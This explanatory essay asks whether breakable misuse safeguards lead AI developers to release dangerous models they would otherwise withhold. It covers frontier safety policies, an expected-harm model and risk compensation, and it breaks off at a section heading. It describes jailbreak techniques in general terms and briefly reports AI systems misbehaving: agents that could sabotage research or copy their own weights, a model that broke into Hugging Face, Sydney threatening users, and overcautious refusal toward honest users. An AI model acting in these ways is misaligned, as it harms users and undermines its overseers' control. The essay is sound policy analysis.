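# Do breakable misuse safeguards lead AI developers to release models they would otherwise withhold?

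## How safeguards against misuse became a condition of release

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models and offer them to the public over the internet. The strongest of these models can find flaws in software and help a beginner with difficult laboratory work. These abilities are useful to programmers and biologists, but also to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, which are any measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model capable of giving it.

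These safeguards stop some misuse, but a determined user can get past them. Developers still cite them as the reason a dangerous model is fit for release. Critics object that a company without a safeguard to cite might have withheld the model, in which case the imperfect safeguard led to the release of a dangerous model. Others reply that somebody would have released a comparable model anyway, or that an imperfect safeguard still stops many attackers.

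### Ability and willingness

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a very large body of text, which includes a good deal of chemistry, virology and computer security. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, which includes training it to refuse certain requests. This later training changes how the model responds but leaves its abilities mostly in place, so a model that refuses to help with a pathogen may still contain the information it withholds.

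Developers measure a model's dangerous abilities separately from its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles severe risks, staff test for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They give it the highest settings and the best available supporting software to find out what an attacker could extract after getting past the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls the unprotected version the "pre-mitigation" assistant and the protected one the "post-mitigation" assistant. The public can use only the post-mitigation assistant, which still has the underlying abilities of the pre-mitigation one.

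The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or someone steals them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that whoever holds the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and access the dangerous capability. If the model stays on the company's servers, a user has to get around the safeguards from outside.

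Some measures reduce a model's dangerous abilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists two: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and making a model "unlearn" it afterwards. Where such a measure works, safeguards have less misuse to prevent, but honest users lose those abilities too.

### The safeguards and how users get past them

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. One classifier can check a request before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user, so someone who gets past the refusal training may still not receive the answer.

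Developers also monitor accounts. They log suspicious requests and pass the worst cases to human reviewers, who can suspend or ban a user and, in extreme cases, report the person to the police. A ban achieves little if the user can immediately open a new account, so the company in the hypothetical deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe checks its customers' identities. It also pays people who report weaknesses, and it retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the attacks it has learned of.

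Under restricted access, a developer gives a model only to users it has vetted, often with fewer safeguards. Safeguards get in the way of some honest work. Biologists who work on vaccines, for instance, have good reasons to ask questions that a classifier would block. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on a new model would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

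A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user might disguise the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or wrap it in a fictional story. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a whole class of dangerous requests. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as well as it would without safeguards.

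Universal jailbreaks worry developers more, because someone building a weapon needs answers to a long series of questions and because one person can pass the technique on to thousands. In a May 2025 note, kept in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said its main fear about weapons was that large numbers of users would gain access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was a likelier route to that than theft of the model. Developers test how hard such a jailbreak is to discover through red-teaming, in which they pay outsiders or invite official bodies to try to break the safeguards.

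A developer can regard its safeguards as sufficient even though jailbreaks exist. OpenAI's framework lists three claims that a company might defend, and only the first depends on the model's refusals holding up against jailbreaks. The first is that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help at all, because the model refuses to give it. The second is that they can get some help, but monitoring catches them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The third is that the people with access would not cause the harm.

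### The rule in the developers' policies

The rule that a model's release depends on its safeguards dates from 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, in which a company states which abilities would pose a severe risk and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and nine contain conditions for halting a release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that METR compared.

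A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model without safeguards dangerous in the wrong hands. In its simplest form, the rule is that the developer tests whether a model crosses the threshold and, if it does, may release it only with safeguards the developer judges sufficient.

OpenAI's framework follows this form closely. The April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it can, for example, carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the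 Critical level, which covers kinds of threat with no ready precedent, the company also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI staff put the evidence into a Safeguards Report. For each way the harm could happen, the report describes the protections, how well they work, and the risk that remains. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and also considers what rival models already make possible. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

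OpenAI applied the rule at its upper level in late summer 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and expanded the testing of its safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold, because with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra broadly two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, having strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Finding a Critical capability led OpenAI to seek adequate safeguards,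 and its policy allowed the release once it was satisfied with them.

OpenAI has said that it will replace its Preparedness Framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer considered the framework a good fit for the systems it was building. OpenAI was responding to Astra and to an incident during testing in which a different, unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The April 2025 version of the framework is still the latest public one. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal duties.

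The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For misuse, they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. A lower tier, so far only for the weapons category, covers significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches either tier, staff build safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a release is below a stated level. Google DeepMind may release the model to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable.

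The framework does not name the people who make up that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary on the update, argues that the governance section is thin and that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. It also writes that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

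Anthropic's policy once contained the strictest form of the rule and now contains a looser one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Under the October 2024 version, a model capable enough to require the company's stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, could be released to the general public only if those safeguards passed intensive red-teaming. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that one company's pause might not make the world safer if others continued. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

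The version in force since July 2026 still has a table of thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the company's first generation, red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and access controls for trusted users who may bypass the classifiers. Another row extends the protections to cover assistance with novel weapons. The table has no separate row for cyberattacks.

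In the same table as these promises, Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that jailbreaking cannot reliably and sustainably defeat its safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the first threshold but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It also does not commit unconditionally to withholding a model whenever it falls short of the standard.

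The company does commit to weighing risks against benefits in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis of that model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

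Each of the three companies judges for itself whether the safeguards on a model it wants to release are good enough. Outsiders may test or comment, and the law has begun to add some pressure. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though the developers still set the thresholds in that framework.

### When safeguards became load bearing

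In the first years of these policies, the rule had little effect because models were too weak to cross the thresholds. A developer could release a model on the ground that even an unprotected version could not do severe harm. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It expected this to change soon, and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the new text, it forecast that safety would "increasingly depend on" having the right safeguards in place.

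A month later, Clymer and colleagues wrote that misuse safeguards "might soon become load bearing for safe deployment". A safeguard is load-bearing when the developer would have no acceptable argument for releasing the model to the public without it. Developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests for years before that, but a jailbreak was mainly an embarrassment when the model was too weak to help with a weapon. Once a model can give that help, a jailbreak removes part of the company's reason for considering the release acceptable.

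Anthropic had just activated its ASL-3 protections for its newest model when, in June 2025, OpenAI explained how it would strengthen safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. From then on, a developer that wanted to show a release was safe had to show how well its safeguards worked.

That showing requires a comparison, and the policies use different baselines. Uplift is the help that a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give. OpenAI measures uplift in biology against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. The companies use these baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous in the first place. To judge a release, Clymer and colleagues have a hypothetical developer estimate the risk if it does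 not deploy the assistant and the risk if it deploys the assistant with safeguards. The developer counts the difference as the risk that the release adds.

That calculation gives the added risk correctly if the developer would otherwise have kept the model from the public. But the developer might instead have released it with weaker protection or given it only to vetted users, or a rival might have released something similar a few months later. A safeguarded release is safer than an unprotected one if the safeguards stop at least some serious misuse, but more dangerous than keeping the model inside the company if some attackers get through and find help they could not have had elsewhere. The same model, with the same safeguards and jailbreaks, can therefore be safer or more dangerous depending on the alternative.

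## The case that breakable safeguards raise total risk

Critics of breakable safeguards take withholding as the alternative to release. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer would not release the bare model, meaning the model without its misuse safeguards.
2. A safeguard makes the release acceptable to the developer.
3. Some users can break the safeguard.
4. Misuse therefore happens that withholding would have prevented.

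A safeguard can stop most of the people who try to misuse a model and still raise total harm. If the developer would have withheld the model without the safeguard, none of those people would have had access to it. The argument depends on the licensing effect, which is how much more likely a developer is to release a model because it can cite a safeguard.

Events in June 2026 fit the first two premises. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic spent months saying Mythos was too dangerous to release*, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos-class systems from the public for a couple of months, citing their abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It then launched Claude Fable 5, a public version with the same class of abilities. When classifiers detect advanced cybersecurity work in a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The order of events does not prove that the classifiers caused the release, since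 Anthropic also had commercial reasons to sell its best model.

The second premise also fits the companies' move from relying on their models' weakness to relying on safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all did this within about three months, once they said their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons.

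There is little dispute about the third premise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that misuse safeguards "are not robust", and they report universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models. They add that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it.

The conclusion also assumes that the attacker could not have done the same harm with a different model. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). An attacker who can do the same harm with one of those models gains nothing by breaking the safeguards on a better one.

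### Release, earlier release and training

In the simplest version of the argument, a company has trained a model, found in testing that it is dangerous, and must now decide whether to release it. A safeguard the company considers good enough leads it to release a model it would otherwise withhold.

A safeguard can also bring a release forward. Without it, the company might still have released the model, but only after spending some months on better protection or waiting for software makers to fix the flaws the model could find. The harm then comes from the extra months in which attackers have access. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay that argues against such waiting, notes that Anthropic had used the first version of Claude Mythos internally since 24 February and had still not released it publicly four months later. The essay tentatively argues that Anthropic should have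 released it soon after training, but makes an exception for people who focus narrowly on human misuse over weeks to months, which is the risk discussed here.

A company that expects its classifiers to hold may also train a model with abilities it would otherwise have left out, for instance by leaving dangerous biology in the training data. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) extends its version of the argument to the decision to start or continue a training run, because a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before anyone deploys it.

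METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that AI agents inside a company could sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside computers, and that tests before deployment do not catch this. David Janků, in CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, adds that a model too dangerous to deploy still exists inside the laboratory, where someone could steal it or release it by accident. Janků gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked.

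Safeguards do little to stop someone who has stolen a model's weights. Guest and colleagues cite work in which researchers largely removed a model's trained-in safety features for a few hundred dollars. So if a company trains a dangerous ability because it expects to have a safeguard, withholding the finished model still leaves more risk than if the company had never trained the ability.

### When a safeguard raises expected harm

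For a finished model, a short calculation shows how good a safeguard has to be. It uses five quantities:

- H is the yearly harm from misuse if the developer releases the bare model.
- s is the share of that misuse, measured by the harm it does, that the safeguard stops.
- p0 is the chance that the developer releases the model without a safeguard.
- p1 is the chance that the developer releases it with one.
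- m is the fraction of the harm that attackers could do with a substitute model, meaning another available model that serves their purpose.

If the developer withholds the model, attackers use the substitute and do mH of harm. A bare release raises the harm to H, so it adds (1 − m)H.

If the developer releases the model with a safeguard, the attackers who get through do (1 − s)H of harm, and those it stops turn to the substitute and do smH. Without the release, there would have been mH of harm anyway, so the release adds (1 − m)(1 − s)H.

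Each addition happens only if the developer releases the model. The expected addition is therefore p0(1 − m)H without a safeguard and p1(1 − m)(1 − s)H with one. The difference is the effect of having the safeguard:

Change in expected harm = (1 − m)H[p1(1 − s) − p0]

This is above zero, and the safeguard raises expected harm, when

s < 1 − p0/p1

Suppose that releasing a model without a safeguard would lead to 100 units of harm a year (H = 100), and that attackers could do half of that harm with a substitute (m = 0.5). Suppose also that the safeguard stops 70% of the misuse (s = 0.7), and that the developer is certain to release the model once it has the safeguard (p1 = 1). The safeguard's effect on total harm then depends on what the developer would have done without it.

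| Chance of release without the safeguard (p0) | Expected harm without the safeguard | Expected harm with the safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 65 | −10 |

The safeguard is equally effective in every row, but it does net harm if the developer would probably have withheld the model without it, and net good if the developer was as likely as not to release the model anyway. If p0 is zero, any imperfect safeguard raises expected harm. If p0 equals p1, the safeguard has no licensing effect, so it helps if it stops any misuse.

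The share of misuse a safeguard must stop to break even depends only on the ratio of the chances of release with and without it. If a cautious developer would release the model 60% of the time with a safeguard and 20% of the time without one, that share is two thirds. A safeguard that stops 70% of misuse would then lower expected harm slightly.

Substitute models shrink the effect without changing its sign. If attackers could do 90% of the harm with another model, the +5 in the table becomes +1 and the −10 becomes −2. The difficulty of carrying out an attack with other models therefore affects how much the release matters, but whether the safeguard does net good still depends on s, p0 and p1.

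### Delay and defensive benefits

The calculation changes a little when the safeguard affects only the timing of a release. Suppose the developer would release the bare model after a delay D, but releases the model immediately if it has the safeguard. Suppose also that the model matters for a period L, after which substitutes have caught up. During the delay, the safeguard adds harm at a yearly rate of (1 − m)(1 − s)H by allowing the early release. For the rest of the period, it prevents harm at a yearly rate of (1 − m)sH, because the bare model would have been out by then. The total change in harm is (1 − m)H(D − sL).

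The safeguard therefore raises total harm only if the delay without it would have lasted more than a fraction s of the whole period, where s is the share of misuse the safeguard stops. If it stops 70% of misuse and the model matters for a year, the delay would have to be longer than about eight and a half months.

However, few developers that delay a release for safety would then release the model without a safeguard. It is more natural to assume that the company would use the delay to build a better safeguard, which it would add on the same date even if it had already released the model. After that date the harm is the same either way, so no later reduction offsets the harm added by releasing early. That added harm is (1 − m)(1 − s)H for each year of the delay. With the numbers in the table, releasing three months early adds 3.75 units of harm, and only a perfect safeguard would bring that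 to zero.

A released model also helps defenders. TechRadar notes that the abilities which worry people in Mythos-class models could help security researchers find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them. Let B be the yearly harm that defenders could prevent with the bare model beyond what they can prevent with other tools, and let f be the share of that defensive work that the safeguard blocks by mistake. The full expression is

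Change in expected harm = (1 − m)H[p1(1 − s) − p0] − B[p1(1 − f) − p0]

In the first row of the table, the safeguard raised expected harm by 5. If defenders could prevent 10 units of harm a year and the safeguard blocks a fifth of their work, the defensive term is 10 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 6. The total is then 5 − 6, or −1, so the safeguard does slightly more good than harm. Defensive benefits matter most where the licensing effect is large, because in those cases defenders would also have lacked the model without the safeguard.

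The speed at which defenders can respond differs greatly between fields. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning of it, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. The defensive benefit could therefore be large for cyberattacks and small for biological weapons, even when one model helps with both.

### Where the calculation is too simple

The calculation uses a single number, s, for the share of misuse that a safeguard stops, but safeguards stop some attackers far more often than others. Suppose a safeguard stops nine of ten attackers, and the tenth is a skilled group that would have done half of the total harm. Then s is only 0.5. A company that counts blocked requests or banned accounts can therefore easily overestimate s.

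Anthropic writes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviour, while others unblock a wide range of harmful answers. A universal jailbreak can bring s close to zero until the developer fixes the weakness. If a safeguard stops 90% of misuse for eleven months and none for one month, it stops an average of about 83% over the year. The figure could be much lower if attackers share the jailbreak and concentrate their attempts in that month. Later evidence from red-teaming and reported abuse gives a rough idea of s for particular attackers, but not a general value.

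A company is also more likely to release a dangerous model without a safeguard if attackers can already get similar help from substitutes, which OpenAI's safety panel takes into account. If m rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the developer's chance of releasing without a safeguard rises with it from 0.2 to 0.5, the change in expected harm moves from +5 to −4. Better substitutes do not reverse the sign with everything else held fixed, but they can reverse it by making the developer more likely to release the model without a safeguard.

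H is hard to estimate too. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that a company that tests only the protected model cannot tell how much risk would follow if its protections failed. A company that tests the model without protections learns what it can do, but must still guess how many people would use it for an attack. H can affect the sign of the result only if defensive benefits are counted, because it must then be weighed against B.

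Nobody can observe p0 directly after a company has released a model with safeguards. The company's policies, its past decisions and its behaviour when a safeguard fails are indirect evidence of what it would have done without safeguards.

### The dangerous valley and false security

The argument has no standard version, but writers have made parts of it, often about AI safety work in general rather than misuse safeguards. *Safeguarding the safeguards* comes closest to a full version when it considers how work on alignment could backfire. It uses "alignment" to mean the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. This includes refusing to help a user with a biological weapon, so the argument covers refusal training.

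Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is "sufficiently safe that the developer is incentivized to deploy it" but still too dangerous for deployment to benefit society. Even a selfish developer would withhold a less safe system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. A system safer than those in the valley would do little harm if released. The valley exists because the developer collects much of the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm.

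In the earlier example, releasing the model without a safeguard adds 50 units of harm a year. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of any harm and gains the equivalent of 2 units from a release, while society as a whole, including the developer, gains 10. Without a safeguard, the developer would bear 5 units of harm to gain 2, so it withholds the model. A release benefits the developer on balance once the safeguard stops more than 60% of the misuse, but it benefits society on balance only above 80%, so the valley runs from 60% to 80%. With a safeguard that stops 70%, the developer releases the model and society bears 15 units of harm for 10 units of benefit.

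A developer can also go wrong because, unlike the one in this example, it does not know how well its safeguard works. Guest and colleagues treat this "false sense of security" as a separate problem. A company may think it has done enough to prevent misuse, "only for malicious users to find unexpected ways to evade these". The researchers offer Tay as a possible example. Microsoft took the chatbot down in 2016 after online trolls got it to post abusive messages.

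The two problems call for different remedies. Better tests and outside auditors can correct a company's overestimate of its safeguard, but they do not help when a company measures the safeguard correctly and releases the model because others will bear most of the harm. For that case, Guest and colleagues suggest that a regulator should be able to block deployments that carry more risk than society is willing to accept. Even a company that weighs all the harm to society can make the first mistake. If it believes that its safeguard stops 95% of misuse when the true figure is 70%, it will release the same model and think the release is justified.

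They still call alignment efforts extremely valuable and expect that institutions can mitigate the problems enough for those efforts to do much more good than harm. They roughly rank four problems by likely damage, though they say they did not work out the order rigorously. They put the risk that safety work may speed up progress in AI abilities first, the false sense of security second, and the dangerous valley third.

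In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, simeon_c (2026) argues that training a model to resist every jailbreak can make it paranoid about anything close to a forbidden subject and lead it to misbehave towards honest users. This is a separate objection to misuse safeguards, because they could do that damage even if they had no influence on whether a company released the model.

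### Safety improvements in models of competition

Economists use the term risk compensation for people taking more risks when an activity becomes safer. Guest and colleagues describe the dangerous valley as an example, and cite formal work on technology races in which the same effect occurs.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to be first to use a powerful technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more or use the technology at once. If it uses the technology, it can choose a version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. An improvement in safety makes any given version less dangerous, but it also makes the riskier versions more attractive. The abstract concludes that when the competitors are not already using the riskiest technology, steps to make the technology safer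 "will be attenuated or reversed by risk compensation".

A related model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe deals with companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates it with an imagined breakthrough that lets every company make its AI systems safer at little cost. A company could keep performance the same and have safer systems. But its rivals may give up the extra safety for higher performance, and then it has to do the same to keep up. A few years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before.

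In this model, small safety improvements help least when companies are already fairly careful. These companies have avoided risky designs, so they can take more risk once safety improves. Reckless companies already push performance as far as they can, so they don't offset a safety improvement by taking more risk. Similarly, in the licensing argument, a breakable safeguard does the most damage when it persuades a cautious company to release a model, because a careless company would have released the model anyway.

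The model gives weaker support to the claim that total risk rises. In most cases, risk compensation cancels some or all of the benefit of a safety improvement but doesn't raise risk above its original level. Modeling Cooperation notes in a footnote that risk can exceed that level only under restrictive assumptions: the improvement works at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins. It considers this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

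That caveat only partly applies to misuse safeguards. Companies in the model adjust performance by degrees, so a small gain in safety produces a small increase in risk-taking. A developer whose policy forbids a release without adequate safeguards makes a yes-or-no decision. When a safeguard just passes the company's test, the public goes from no access to full access, so a small improvement can greatly increase exposure. The increase in risk then depends on the company's willingness to hold back without the safeguard, not on the model's rule for picking a winner.

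Competition could make companies less willing to withhold a dangerous model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As its title indicates, falling behind led people to develop unsafely. If companies behave the same way, one that trails its rivals is more likely to release a dangerous model even without good safeguards. Adding a safeguard would then do more good, because the company would have been less likely to withhold the model without it.

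### An earlier dispute over RLHF

AI safety researchers had already argued over a similar question when ChatGPT appeared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. Some of its inventors hoped it would make AI systems safer. It also made chatbots more pleasant to use, and developers now use it in refusal training.

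Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against the charge that it had sped up AI development. In the comments, a critic argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. Earlier chatbots had been hard to control, and the critic thought their biggest problem was the difficulty of keeping them from saying controversial things. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

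Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the models behind them were much weaker, and that other methods, such as training on examples of good conversations, would have worked almost as well. Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure after the critic compared it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks.

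Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that developing something sooner matters even if others would have developed it later, and that the size of a harmful side effect has to be compared with the size of the benefits. Both replies also apply to misuse safeguards. The delay calculation measures the harm from an earlier release, and s measures the benefit to compare with it.

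The critic cited as evidence Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened users in early 2023. The critic thought Microsoft had built Sydney without RLHF, relying on someone else's guesses about its training. The critic called the result "economically unviable" and inferred that RLHF had been essential to ChatGPT's success. Guest and colleagues later suggested that Microsoft's failure to use RLHF might have been good for the world, because Sydney's behaviour alerted people to a problem that RLHF would have hidden.

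Microsoft had released Sydney to the public anyway. This counts against the first premise, because a company in a hurry did not wait for the better safeguard. But Sydney is weak evidence about how companies would handle dangerous models, since it could embarrass Microsoft but not give an attacker much help with a weapon.

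## The reply that withholding a model is rarely a real option

The critics' argument applies only if the developer would have withheld the model without a safeguard to cite. Many people at AI companies reply that a developer can rarely withhold a model, or can do so only for a few months. Anthropic makes the fullest case in the introduction to its current policy, arguing that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build better protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

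Executives have made the same point. Semafor reported in February 2026 that an Anthropic executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation.

The reply contains four claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

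- Commercial pressure would lead the company to release the model anyway, with weaker safeguards.
- Rivals will soon offer the same abilities, so withholding gains only a few months.
- A model that stays inside the company is still dangerous, and secret use of it concentrates power.
- Withholding denies defenders a tool they need.

If commercial pressure is strong enough that developers would release a model even without safeguards, then the safeguards have no licensing effect. The availability of substitute models only reduces the harm from a release, so the licensing effect can remain. The claims about internal use and defenders concern downsides of withholding that we would miss if we counted only misuse.

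### What the policies allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes part of this reply in a section on "marginal risk". If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to its own, it may lower the level of safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

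Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. It is narrower than the general argument about competition, because a forecast that a rival will release something dangerous is not enough to trigger it. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no protection. The condition on overall risk is harder to meet, though it gets easier as rivals make more harm possible.

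An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes two situations in which the company will delay development and deployment if necessary. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk before going ahead.

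"Highly capable" here refers to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress. A model could help a novice make a biological weapon without meeting that definition, so neither commitment would oblige Anthropic to withhold it. In April 2026, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the February rewrite, concludes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models", but credits it for admitting this openly.

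### Would commercial pressure force a release?

In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. On 9 September, less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios ran a report headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

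This is good evidence that the pressure exists, but weaker evidence about what a company would do with one dangerous model. The signatories were writing about the pace of automated AI research across the industry. A long slowdown in that research would hurt a company far more than holding back a finished model for a few months. A company that wants to release a model also benefits if people believe it had no choice.

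OpenAI's conduct that summer shows that a company can accept some delay on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the company's newest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. However, the pause was short and came after OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems.

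Anthropic's experience also counts against the strongest form of the claim. In announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, though it doubted that this would remain possible at higher levels, where some protections might need help from governments. It also said the old policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) still gave the lack of sufficiently robust safeguards as the company's reason for not offering Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

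A developer cannot easily claim both that its policy stops it from releasing dangerous models and that it would have released this one anyway. If the policy does restrain the developer, then finding an acceptable safeguard does lead to a release, as the critics maintain. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the safeguard makes the release safer without having caused it, but the developer's promise to withhold the model was empty.

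The claim is more plausible if competition affects how the company judges its safeguards. Staff in a hurry might accept a classifier that they would otherwise have sent back for more work. The company would then release the model with weaker safeguards while still believing that it had followed its policy. In that case commercial pressure would contribute to the licensing effect, because it would make staff more likely to treat a poor safeguard as sufficient grounds for release.

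### How soon substitute models arrive

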